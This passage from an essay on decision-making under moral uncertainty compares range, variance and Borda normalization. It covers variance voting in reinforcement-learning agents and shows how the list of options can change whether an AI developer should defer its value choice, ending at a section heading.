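But the improvement is a matter of degree. Suppose that half of all options involve a lie, so that lying is two standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist view, and that the woman has five relatives in the house, each counting as one happy life. With 1% credence in absolutism, she may lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 250 lives. That is far less than the 20 billion lives between the two limits, and whether the standard deviation is that small depends on how rare the catastrophic options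 are. If one option in a million were at either limit, the standard deviation would be about ten million lives and the lie would still be forbidden.

### Two arguments for variance

In addition to cases, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give two formal definitions of equal say, each of which leads to variance normalization under certain assumptions.

One starts from a theory that is indifferent between all options. Such a theory has no influence, so it seems natural to measure another theory's influence by how far its scores are from indifference. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with one option's score on each axis, and the indifferent theories form the diagonal line on which the two scores are equal. A theory that scores the options 3 and 4 is close to the line, and one that scores them −4 and 1 is five times as far away. With n options the graph has n dimensions, but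 the idea is the same. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean score, and the distance to it is

√[(CW(X₁) − μ)² + … + (CW(Xₙ) − μ)²] = √n·σ

Since n is the same for all theories, equal distances mean equal standard deviations. In the developer's table, the distances are 7.5 for T1 and 9.1 for T2. T2 therefore has too much influence as written, and counting each T2 point as 0.83 of a T1 point corrects this.

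The argument assumes that distance should be measured in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the separate differences, as when walking along a grid of streets, the same reasoning equalizes the average distance from the median. If distance is the single largest difference, the reasoning equalizes the range, so a supporter of Lockhart can use the argument too. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour straight-line distance because only it treats all directions in the space equally, but they admit that this choice is not obviously correct. The argument also gives every option the same weight, so the result depends on which options are listed, as a later section explains.

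The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. The equivalent for a moral theory is the effect of a tiny increase in credence in it when nothing is known about how the rest of the credence is divided. Suppose one option leads another by some margin. The increase moves the margin by an amount proportional to the gap between the two options on that theory, and it reverses their order only if the margin was smaller than that amount. If all small margins are about equally likely, the chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap.

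For the theories to have equal chances of being decisive, their average gaps between pairs of options would therefore have to be equal. T1's six gaps add up to 32 and T2's to 38, so k would be about 0.84. But a theory also gains more from reversing a choice when the gap is larger. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives the square of the gap, and the average squared gap depends only on the variance. This last step requires measuring the gain in the same unit used to make the decision.

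This argument needs more assumptions. The possible divisions of credence must form a smooth spread that favours no option, and the chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are available. The authors also have to choose to count the size of a win as well as its likelihood, which they think is more natural. They prefer variance normalization overall because it is the only rule that both arguments support.

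The voting argument equalizes the theories' average influence across many possible divisions of credence, but a developer has only one. At p = 0.4, a little more credence in either T1 or T2 changes nothing, because deferring wins comfortably under both rules. A developer that makes the choice about an AI's values only once may wonder why influence averaged over imagined cases should matter. The distance argument avoids this difficulty but relies more heavily on a geometrical preference.

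The choice of rule matters less to the developer than these disputes might suggest, because all the features mentioned so far give similar exchange rates for the table.

| Feature that the rule equalizes | k | Deferring wins for p between |
|---|---|---|
| Mean to best option | 1.20 | 0.23 and 0.64 |
| Worst to best option (range) | 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.60 |
| Average gap between two options | 0.84 | 0.17 and 0.56 |
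| Variance | 0.83 | 0.17 and 0.55 |
| Worst option to mean | 0.80 | 0.17 and 0.55 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.67 | 0.14 and 0.50 |

For any credence in T1 between 0.23 and 0.50, all six rules favour deferring. That agreement helps a developer who has already accepted giving the theories equal say, but it is not evidence that the true stakes are similar, because each rule makes some measure of spread equal by design. Even if welfare mattered a hundred times as much as self-government, none of the six results would change.

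### Variance voting in learning agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tried the variance rule in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, they replaced the single reward with a separate set of scores for each moral theory. They first confirmed the problem of units. Multiplying a rule-based theory's scores by ten changed the behavior of an agent that maximized expected choiceworthiness but did not affect an agent that used variance.

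Philosophers had mostly discussed single decisions, but a learning agent makes a sequence of them. For each theory, Ecoffet and Lehman estimated the total choiceworthiness that would follow from each action. They calculated the variance of these estimates across actions at each moment, then averaged it over the moments the agent encountered. Dividing each theory's estimates by the square root of its average variance gives theories equal influence over the whole sequence, while letting each have more influence at moments when more is at stake according to that theory.

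They compared variance voting with Nash voting, in which a separate neural network represents each theory and casts votes from a fixed budget to influence the agent's actions. The tests were trolley problems on a small grid. A trolley heads for one to ten people, and the agent can divert it so that it hits one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the rule-based theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. Under variance voting, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley as the group grew.

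A second problem resembles the developer's choice more closely. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with X people on the track | −X | 0 |

When X is more than one, diverting is a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Apart from minor artefacts of training, Nash voting never chose it, because each network cast its votes for the option its theory ranked first. Variance voting chose it whenever the two credences were fairly close. Deferring is the same kind of compromise, so a developer who used Nash voting in a single decision between T1 and T2 would never defer.

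Another experiment shows a mistake to avoid when scoring deferral. To push the man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. Agents trained with a standard method often lied and then did not push him, which is worse than doing nothing on the rule-based theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Each theory's estimate for the lie assumed that the same theory would also control the next step, but control went to whichever theory had more influence by then. Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by training the estimates on what the agent actually did next. A developer would make the same mistake by scoring deferral on T1 as if the later choice were certain to follow T1. T1's score of 4 in the table avoids this by including the 30% chance that people settle on T2 even though T1 is correct.

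Ecoffet and Lehman also found weaknesses in variance voting. Adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. They constructed a case in which training could never settle, because whichever action the agent chose led it into situations that changed the variances in favour of the other action. They suggested that an agent allowed to randomize would find a stable answer, but did not test this. The grids were tiny, the researchers wrote the moral scores by hand, and each result came from a single training run. The experiments show that variance voting can work as a procedure and find compromises, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform with real moral scores.

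Later work has mostly moved away from normalization. Szabo and colleagues cite these experiments but argue that large differences in stakes are part of the theories themselves, so normalization cannot simply remove them. Their trimmed mean and median need a common scale, so neither helps with T1 and T2 if the two theories don't share one.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, question the fixed credences. They suggest that a robot should give utilitarianism less credence for actions whose consequences it cannot predict well, even if it keeps the usual credence for other actions. This adjustment can lead the robot to choose an action that scores lower on both theories it considers. In one example, a firefighting robot scores the left room 1 and 4 on two theories and the right room 0 and 3. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the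 expected totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes right.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole. Ecoffet and Lehman proved that variance voting with fixed credences cannot produce such a reversal, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors rule it out by assuming that credence in a theory does not depend on the option. Under both rules, the developer would still prefer deferring (D) over today's law and custom (S) after the adjustment, because D's lower score on the two theories is still above S's higher score.

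Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that researchers who train moral agents by reinforcement learning now typically overlook moral philosophy. The normalization formulas, however, are common in language model training, where developers combine rewards with different scales. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) converts two extra rewards to z-scores so that they count comparably, and *Manifold Bandits* (2026) recommends scaling its training signals to run from 0 to 1. *GoLongRL* (2026) describes dividing each task's signal by the square root of its average variance within prompts, much as Ecoffet and Lehman did across moments.

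Normalizing rewards in AI training has a problem that also applies to moral theories. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that if a model's answers to a prompt all have nearly the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them, including errors in the rewards. Removing that step improved the quality and variety of the answers in a setting with noisy rewards. Suppose the four options were almost equally good on T1, and the small differences in their scores came from the developer's own rough estimates. Either rule would magnify those errors until they had as much influence on the decision as the real differences on T2.

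## Borda scoring

Range and variance normalization rescale the gaps between a theory's scores, so they don't work for ordinal theories, which have no such gaps. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

T2 might be like this too. Someone who thinks people should shape their own future may be sure B is better than D, and D better than S, but doubt there is any fact about which gamble between B and A would be as good as D.

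If T2 only ranks the options, scoring B, D, S and A as 10, 9, 1 and 0 is no better than scoring them as 10, 2, 1 and 0. Both sets already run from 0 to 10, so the range rule changes neither. With a credence of one half in each theory, each commitment has an expected score of 5, while deferring scores 6.5 with the first set and 3 with the second. The range rule therefore switches from deferring to committing, and so does the variance rule. The verdict depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which have no meaning in T2.

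### Theories as voters

The same difficulty arises in elections when ballots rank the candidates but don't record how strongly voters prefer one to the next. MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat each theory as a voter, with its ranking as the ballot and the decision-maker's credence in it as the number of votes. Voters also have unequal numbers of votes in bodies such as the European Council, where a country's votes depend on its population.

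The rule they recommend is the Borda rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it, minus the number that the theory ranks above it. The next step is to multiply each score by the credence in that theory and add up:

Borda total for X = Σᵢ pᵢ·[(options below X on theory i) − (options above X on theory i)]

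The option with the highest total wins. Subtracting the number of options ranked above matters only when a theory ranks some options as tied. It makes every theory's scores add up to zero, so that ties do not give one theory more total points than another.

In the book's main example, a judge called Julia is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely.

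| Julia's options | Utilitarian view (35%) | Common-sense view (34%) | Duty-based view (31%) | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

If Julia followed the theory she considers most likely, she would convict an innocent man, the option that the other two theories rank last. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

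A common objection to using the Borda rule in real elections, that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, doesn't apply to comparing moral theories. Theories aren't agents who can misreport their rankings, and a person who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only themselves.

### Why the steps are equal

Voting theorists usually prefer methods that compare candidates in pairs and elect any candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. Julia's case doesn't distinguish these methods from the Borda rule, because the retrial wins under both.

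MacAskill and colleagues reject pairwise methods because they violate a condition called Updating Consistency, which requires that raising the credence in a theory, and lowering the others in proportion, not make the result worse according to that theory. In their example, Jane, a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory, has four options and some credence in each of five moral views. One pairwise method, which chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, tells her to arm her soldiers more heavily. She then hears new arguments for the strictest view, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now tells her to bomb an ammunition factory, which the strictest view considers worse than arming the soldiers more heavily. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every method that always chooses the pairwise winner has reversals like this in some cases.

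Scoring rules are the only commonly discussed voting methods that avoid them. A scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking and adds up the points each option earns. One such rule gives points only to first place, which amounts to choosing the option most likely to be best, but it would make Julia convict. Requiring every position to earn more points than the one below it excludes that rule and leaves many others.

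A condition called Cancellation narrows the choice to one. It requires that if, for every pair of options, a person thinks it equally likely that either is the better one, then all the options tie. Suppose a person gives equal credence to two theories that rank three options in opposite orders. The middle option earns the points for second place from both theories, and each of the others earns the points for first place from one theory and for last place from the other. A tie therefore requires

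first + last = 2 × second

so the step from first to second must equal the step from second to third. With more options, a larger mix of rankings leads to the same result. In 1974 H. P. Young proved that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

Maskin gives another argument for the Borda rule in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin argues that this condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from accounting for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Only the Borda rule satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with several other standard ones.

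This argument suits people better than ordinal theories. A voter who places many candidates between two others probably feels strongly about the difference, but an ordinal theory has no strengths of preference for its ranking to reveal. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney similarly objects that the Borda rule's sensitivity to other options is plausible only if its scores stand in for hidden information about the size of the gaps between options. The scores could play roughly that role for a developer who thinks T1 and T2 have scales but can't estimate any of the gaps. A developer who thinks the theories only rank options can't use this defence and has to rely on Cancellation.

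### Whether a compromise deserves preference

Cancellation matters for deferring (D) because D lies between two commitments, A and B, that the theories rank in opposite orders. If these were the only three options, T1 would rank them A, D, B and T2 would rank them B, D, A. With a credence of one half in each theory, all three would have the same Borda score. Many people would instead favour D, which both theories rank second.

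At other credences, deferring would lose. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* works through a case of this form, with 80% credence in Kantianism and 20% in contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree to. If an option gets one point from a theory for each option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by credence, the three options score 1.6, 1 and 0.4. The middle option scores 1 whatever the credences are, and the favourite of the more likely theory always scores more.

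MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring the middle option resembles risk aversion. They are neutral about risk when they can calculate expected choiceworthiness, so they think they should also be neutral when they have only rankings. This won't persuade anyone who thinks caution is reasonable in both cases.

An example in MacAskill's thesis suggests a better reason to accept the tie. A doctor doesn't know which of two conditions a patient has. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures the patient in either case. If a complete cure scores 100 and death scores 0, the third drug scores 99 under both conditions and is clearly the right choice. If it instead left the patient barely alive, with a score of 1 under both, it would be a terrible choice, although the order of the drugs under each condition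 would be the same. Someone who has only the two rankings doesn't know how good the middle option is, so they have no more reason to favour it than to avoid it.

### The developer's table

Deferring does better in the full table because both theories rank D above S, so the pairs no longer cancel out.

| Option | T1 | T2 | Borda total | p = 0.25 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
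| A: commit to T1's values | 3 | −3 | 6p − 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| B: commit to T2's values | −3 | 3 | 3 − 6p | 1.5 | 0 | −0.78 |
| S: lock in today's law and custom | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D: defer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If p is the credence in T1, deferring beats A when 6p − 3 < 1 and beats B when 3 − 6p < 1, so it wins when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. This interval is symmetrical around 1/2 because deferring ranks second on both theories. Deferring wins between 0.20 and 0.60 under the range rule, and between about 0.17 and 0.55 under the variance rule.

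All three rules recommend deferring when p is between 1/3 and about 0.55, but their recommendations differ on both sides of that interval. At p = 0.25, the Borda rule recommends committing to T2's values, while the other two recommend deferring. At p = 0.63, the Borda rule recommends deferring, while the other two recommend committing to T1's values.

The Borda rule differs because it ignores how much each theory loses by delay. Deferring keeps 0.40 of what is at stake on T1 and 0.90 on T2. Borda scores place deferring two-thirds of the way from the rival's commitment to the theory's own on both theories, so they overstate its value on T1 and understate it on T2. T1's score for deferring could be anywhere strictly between 2 and 10 without changing Borda's recommendation at any credence.

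At p = 0.25, the rule therefore gives up 4 points on T1 to gain the 1 point that deferring would lose on T2. A pairwise method would ignore even more, because with only two theories the more likely one determines every comparison, so deferring could never win outright.

MacAskill and colleagues object to the Borda rule on the same grounds whenever theories have interval scales. In the case that illustrated range normalization, three options scored 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. At equal credences the Borda rule ties all three, so it misses the strong case for the middle option. With 51% credence in the first theory, it chooses the first option, which gains a tenth of the range on the first theory compared with the middle option but loses nine-tenths on the second. They therefore reserve the rule for theories that only rank options. A developer who trusts the gaps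 between scores in the table should not use it, even though it prevents any theory from swamping the others.

### Combining ordinal and interval-scale theories

Many people will have some credence both in theories that only rank options and in theories that score them. Makins, who would compare a person's desires instead of the theories' scores, thinks ordinal theories need no special rules. Those who work with the theories themselves need a way to combine rankings with scores.

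MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend doing this in one step. They convert each ordinal theory's ranking to Borda scores, scale these to have the same variance as the scores of the interval-scale theories, and maximize the expected total. Interval-scale theories that can be compared with each other keep their shared scale, and the rule adjusts their variance as a group. The converted scores only give an ordinal theory the equal say that normalization is meant to provide, and do not measure choiceworthiness.

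The method lets the developer treat either theory as ordinal without discarding the other's scores.

| Theories that only rank the options | Deferring wins for p between |
|---|---|
| Neither (variance rule) | 0.17 and 0.55 |
| T2 only | 0.46 and 0.53 |
| T1 only | 0.11 and 0.69 |
| Both (Borda rule) | 0.33 and 0.67 |

If T2 only ranks the options, the developer loses the information that deferring is almost as good as B on T2, and deferring wins in only a narrow band. If T1 only ranks the options, the developer loses the information that delay loses significant value on T1, and deferring wins in a wide band. So whether T2 has a scale can matter more to the decision than the choice of normalization rule.

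The one-step method replaced an earlier proposal to combine comparable theories first and then apply the Borda rule to the result. That proposal violated Updating Consistency. In the book's example, a person has 4/9 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks X above Y above Z. Two comparable theories score X, Y and Z at 20, 10 and 0 (credence 2/9) and at 0, 10 and 20 (credence 3/9). Together, the comparable theories favour Z and outweigh the ordinal theory, so Z wins. If the person then drops the theory that scores X at 20, the ordinal theory has 4/7 of the credence and X wins, even though the person has lost confidence in a theory on which X is best. The one-step method selects X in both cases.

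Tarsney shows that the one-step method has reversals of its own, using three interval-scale theories of which only the first two are comparable.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second | 4/10 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 3/10 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first theory's enormous score for Z accounts for most of the variance it shares with the second. Scaling that variance down leaves both theories almost no influence on the choice between X and Y, so the third theory decides and Y wins. Once the person drops the first theory, the second outweighs the third and X wins. Losing confidence in a theory that ranks X first has again made X win.

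Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible method satisfies Updating Consistency in every case. This weakens the argument for the Borda rule, which relied on the condition to exclude pairwise methods. The Borda rule still satisfies the condition when every theory only ranks the options, but the condition is harder to treat as a strict requirement if any method for mixed cases will violate it.

Tarsney also objects that Borda scores add information that an ordinal theory doesn't contain, and tentatively prefers a two-stage method. The first stage combines theories that call for the same rule, and the second combines the results using only the structure that all theories share. For a developer who thinks that T1 has a scale and T2 only ranks options, the first stage changes nothing. Tarsney allows that the theories might share only a division of options into permissible and impermissible,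 and in that case would choose the option most likely to be permissible. Each theory permits only its own commitment, so the developer would follow the more likely theory and never defer, however little would be lost by delay on either theory.

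## How the list of options changes the verdict

Whether T2 has a scale is a question about T2 itself. The advice of all three rules also depends on something outside both theories, namely which options the developer wrote down. On the original list of four, the rules recommend deferring at these credences in T1:

| Rule | Deferring wins for p between |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.20 and 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.17 and 0.55 |
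| Borda | 0.33 and 0.67 |

The cases below change only the list. Every score in the developer's table stays the same.

### Two options

At p = 0.55 all three rules recommend deferring, though the variance rule only just does. Suppose the company's board then considers only two options, committing to T1's values or deferring. T1 favours committing by 6 points and T2 favours deferring by 9. But with two options each theory has only one gap, and each rule makes that gap the same size for both theories. The range rule scores the options 1 and 0, and the variance and Borda rules score them 1 and −1. All three therefore compare p with 1 − p, and at 0.55 they recommend committing.

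The 6 and the 9 no longer affect the verdict, which would be the same if deferring lost only a thousandth of a point on T1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that, when the list has two options, the sizes of such losses don't matter under any method that rescales theories by a statistical feature of the current list. If the choice is between deferring and committing to T2's values, the rules defer only when p is above one half. So unless p is exactly one half, one of the commitments beats deferring when the two are compared alone, even where deferring wins on the list of all three options.

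Gustafsson thinks that anyone who avoids comparing theories must follow the one with slightly more credence in a case like this. Without comparisons, all one can say is that the two theories favor opposite options and that one has slightly more credence, so it is hard to see what else a conscientious person could do. This is fair if nothing is known beyond the two options. But the developer also knows what share of the value deferring keeps on each theory, and still knows it when B is left off the list.

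### Removing, splitting and adding options

Nobody has a reason to choose S, today's law and custom, since deferring (D) is better on both theories. Yet if S is removed from the list, the Borda rule no longer favors deferring. D is then only a compromise between two opposed commitments and can at best tie with them, and at p = 0.55 the rule favors committing to T1's values. Removing S doesn't change the range rule's verdict, and it only moves the variance band to between 0.19 and 0.58.

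MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a hiring decision. Jason has three applicants: a single mother with no other job prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other job options. Jason divides his credence among three moral views.

| Jason's view | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
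| Compassion | 30% | Mother | Graduate | Young man |
| Qualification | 30% | Graduate | Young man | Mother |
| Benefit to society | 40% | Young man | Mother | Graduate |

The Borda rule selects the young man and puts the graduate last. If the mother withdraws, the graduate wins, because two views with a combined credence of 60% rank him above the young man.

Splitting an option can change the verdict, just as removing one can. At p = 0.65 the Borda rule recommends deferring, which scores 1, over committing to T1's values (option A), which scores 0.9. If A is split into two versions that differ only in the programming language the engineers would use, each version still scores 0.9. But deferring now ranks below two options on T1, the more likely theory, so its score falls to 0.7 and the rule recommends committing to T1's values.

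The variance rule can move in the opposite direction. At p = 0.57 it recommends A on the original list and D once A appears twice. The second copy adds more to the spread of T1's scores than to T2's, so the rule scales T1's scores down slightly relative to T2's, which gives T2 more influence. Copies don't affect the range rule, since they don't change the best or worst score.

The philosopher Graham Oddie raised this objection to the Borda rule with a trolley case. A bystander can let a train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian views. The Borda totals are 0.5 for flicking the switch, 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for pushing. If she notices that the switch can go left or right with the same result, the total for doing nothing rises to 0.6, and it now scores higher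 than flicking the switch either way. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this is bizarre.

The most damaging change is to add an option that nobody would consider. Let X be releasing the AI with no value target. X scores 1 on T1 because it might produce some welfare by accident, and −90 on T2 because people would lose all control over their future. Deferring beats X on both theories.

| | T1 range | T2 range | k | Deferring at p = 0.5 | A at p = 0.5 | Range rule's choice |
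|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without X | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 | D |
| With X | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.45 | 5 | A |

T2 scores X so low that the 9-point gap between deferring and A, which had made up most of T2's range, is now less than a tenth of it. The variance rule gives almost the same exchange rate, about 0.09, and also switches to A. In effect, T2 loses its influence over the choice between deferring and A because of its very low score for X, an option that was never a serious candidate. The "doomsday" action in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments had a similar effect. The Borda rule still defers at p = 0.5, because under that rule it doesn't matter whether X comes last by one point or by ninety.

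| Options on the list | Range | Variance | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S, D | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| A and D only | below 0.50 | below 0.50 | below 0.50 |
| S removed | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.58 | never |
| A split in two | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| D split in two | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| X added | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.25 to 0.67 |

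Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate does not have this problem. If the developer had independent grounds for k = 1, deferring would win between 0.20 and 0.60 whatever options of this kind someone added to A, B and D.

### Giving each option a size

The standard fix is to assign every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow, for example, takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3pm tomorrow. An option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. The variance rule weights each option by its size when calculating the mean and the spread.

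Giving each option a size prevents splitting from changing the verdict. If the four options have a size of 1/4 each and A divides into two versions of 1/8, the totals at p = 0.65 are still 0.25 for D and 0.225 for A. In the trolley case, flipping the switch wins whether or not the switch has two directions. Sizes also let the Borda rule handle infinitely many options. For example, sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2, so an option that ranks above all of them has a definite score.

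When X is added, the variance rule's verdict depends on how large a share of the total X makes up. Suppose X makes up 1% and the other four options share the rest equally. T2's standard deviation is then 10.5 against 3.7 for T1, so k is about 0.36, and at p = 0.5 the variance rule commits to T1's values. If X makes up only 0.1%, k is about 0.69 and the rule narrowly defers. The verdict switches when X makes up roughly one part in 800. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that releasing an AI with no value target is a thousandth of the space of possibilities and not a hundredth. Weighting options by size doesn't help the range rule, because an option at the extreme sets the range however small it is.

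The Borda rule's verdict depends just as much on the sizes, though it is sensitive to the size of S. If S makes up 1% of the total and the other three options share the rest equally, deferring wins only between 0.49 and 0.51. If S makes up half, deferring wins between 0.20 and 0.80. The repair therefore replaces the question of how to count options with the question of how large each one is, which is no easier to answer.

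Pivato (2021), in *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord*, a review of the book, objects that the sizes have no independent motivation, and Gustafsson agrees that they are ad hoc. Gustafsson also asks where they come from. They can't be the decision-maker's present credences about which options are available, since options known to be unavailable would then have size zero and the original problems would return. *Statistical normalization methods* suggests using a person's fundamental prior instead, meaning the credences they would have before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today could depend on the priors they had in the past.

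His other objection is that sizes deal with splitting but not with duplicates. Dividing A into two versions does not change its total size. But suppose a second company offers to build an AI with the same T1 values, and both theories score its offer exactly as they score A. If each of the five options now has a size of 1/5, the two offers together are larger than A was alone, and the Borda rule at p = 0.65 switches from deferring to committing, just as it did when A was split and the rule did not use sizes. The verdict therefore depends on whether the second offer counts as a new option or as part of A, although this makes no moral difference on either theory.

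### Narrow and broad lists

The rules used so far are narrow, meaning they depend only on the options available now. Broad rules depend on all the options a person might ever face. They fix the exchange rate in advance, so adding X to the agenda could not change it. MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer narrow rules in their book with Bykvist and broad rules in their paper with Cotton-Barratt.

The paper gives two reasons against narrow rules. First, a narrow rule makes each theory's stakes the same size in every decision, so it cannot reflect that whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. Second, narrow rules give cyclic advice. The paper proves this with three theories, and the proof carries over directly to the developer's options. Suppose the developer divides credence over three views instead of two.

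| View | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 40% | A | D | B |
| Keep the future open | 30% | D | B | A |
| Settle the matter now | 30% | B | A | D |

When only two options are compared, every narrow rule picks the one favored by the majority of credence. Committing to T1's values (A) beats deferring (D) with 70% of credence, deferring beats committing to T2's values (B) with 70%, and committing to T2's values beats committing to T1's with 60%. If the board compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the order determines the result. Starting with A against D leads to B, starting with D against B leads to A, and starting with A against B leads to D. The paper presents cycles as a reason to reject narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one, and gives more weight to the point about stakes.

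MacAskill and colleagues answer both points in the book. On stakes, they reply as they did to critics of equal say, that theories without a true comparison have no relative stakes to respect. They are less sure about the cycles, and concede that narrow rules violate a plausible requirement called Contraction Consistency, on which removing options a person would not have chosen should not change the choice. Jason's case is an example. The usual argument for the requirement is that someone whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each swap and finish with a worse version of what they started with. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that such people can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that very minimal reasoning backwards from later choices defeats Ahmed's defence.

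Their own case for narrow rules is mostly practical. A developer can say roughly where deferring ranks among four options, but can hardly say where it ranks among all conceivable options. They also think narrow rules cope better with a theory that leaves some options incomparable, which could otherwise make the overall verdict incomplete too. The paper grants that broad rules are hard to use, but replies that it is describing which choice is correct, not how to find it.

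That reply is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it gives a developer little guidance. Suppose that, over all the choices the developer might face, the standard deviation of T1's scores is a thousandth of the gap between A and B, and the standard deviation of T2's is a hundredth of it. The AI decision is then ten times as exceptional on T1 as on T2, so k is 0.1, and the broad variance rule commits to T1's values at p = 0.5. If the two figures are swapped, k is 10 and the rule commits to T2's values. Deferring wins at p = 0.5 only if the two figures are fairly close. Nobody knows either figure, and the first pattern is as easy to argue for as the second.

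Broad rules also need sizes to work. Gustafsson points out that with infinitely many possible options, an ordinary Borda score would often be infinity minus infinity. Total welfare has no upper limit, so T1 would have no best possible option and no range. Sizes can give T1 a variance, provided that extreme futures have sizes small enough to keep the sum finite. But then the objections to fundamental priors apply fully, because the exchange rate depends entirely on those priors.

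One compromise is to normalize over all the plans that were available at some starting point. Gustafsson objects that options that are no longer available should not affect what a conscientious person does now, and that there is no special reason to favor any one starting point. Rules that use only the current options also run into problems when those options change during the wait, as the next section discusses.

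### Drafting the list

Theories cannot misreport their rankings, but whoever chooses the list of options can still steer the result without misstating any score. Under the range or variance rule, someone who wants T1's values can add an option that T2 scores very low, such as X. Someone who wants T2's values can add one that T1 scores very low. If that option scores −90 on T1 and 1 on T2, both rules commit to B at p = 0.5. With both options on the list, the two theories have similar spreads again, and deferring wins for p between about 0.20 and 0.60.

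Removing every option that another option beats on every theory, before applying a rule, is only a partial safeguard. It removes X, but it also removes S, and the Borda rule then never defers. It also leaves in slightly different proposals, such as a harsher form of A that scores 10.1 on T1 and −90 on T2, because no other option beats this one on both theories. With that option on the list, the range and variance rules both still switch to A.

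Honest drafters can also distort the result. An advocate of deferring might, to be thorough, list a pause under the company's own board and a pause under an international body as separate options. If the two scored alike on both theories, listing both would narrow the Borda band to between 0.38 and 0.63 and lower the top of the variance band from 0.55 to 0.54. At p = 0.55, the variance rule would then select committing to T1's values because the drafter had listed two kinds of pause instead of one.

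Deliberate steering would be harder if the list were fixed before anyone scored it, or if someone with no stake in the result drew it up. But neither safeguard settles whether X belongs on the list. The range rule defers at credences between 0.20 and 0.60 without X and between 0.02 and 0.13 with it, so it never defers on both lists at the same credence. Nor does the variance rule. A developer who uses either rule should therefore work out the verdict on several lists that a reasonable person might draw up. If the verdicts differ, the developer has to defend the choice of list as a judgment about which possibilities should set the scale for each theory.

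## Normalizing again after the wait

When people defer the choice, the later deciders will face different options from those the developer listed and will have different credences. If they use a narrow rule, they will also set a new scale. Gustafsson objects that rules that avoid comparison can lead to a plan that is worse on every theory, and this objection applies here.

### A plan that is worse on both theories

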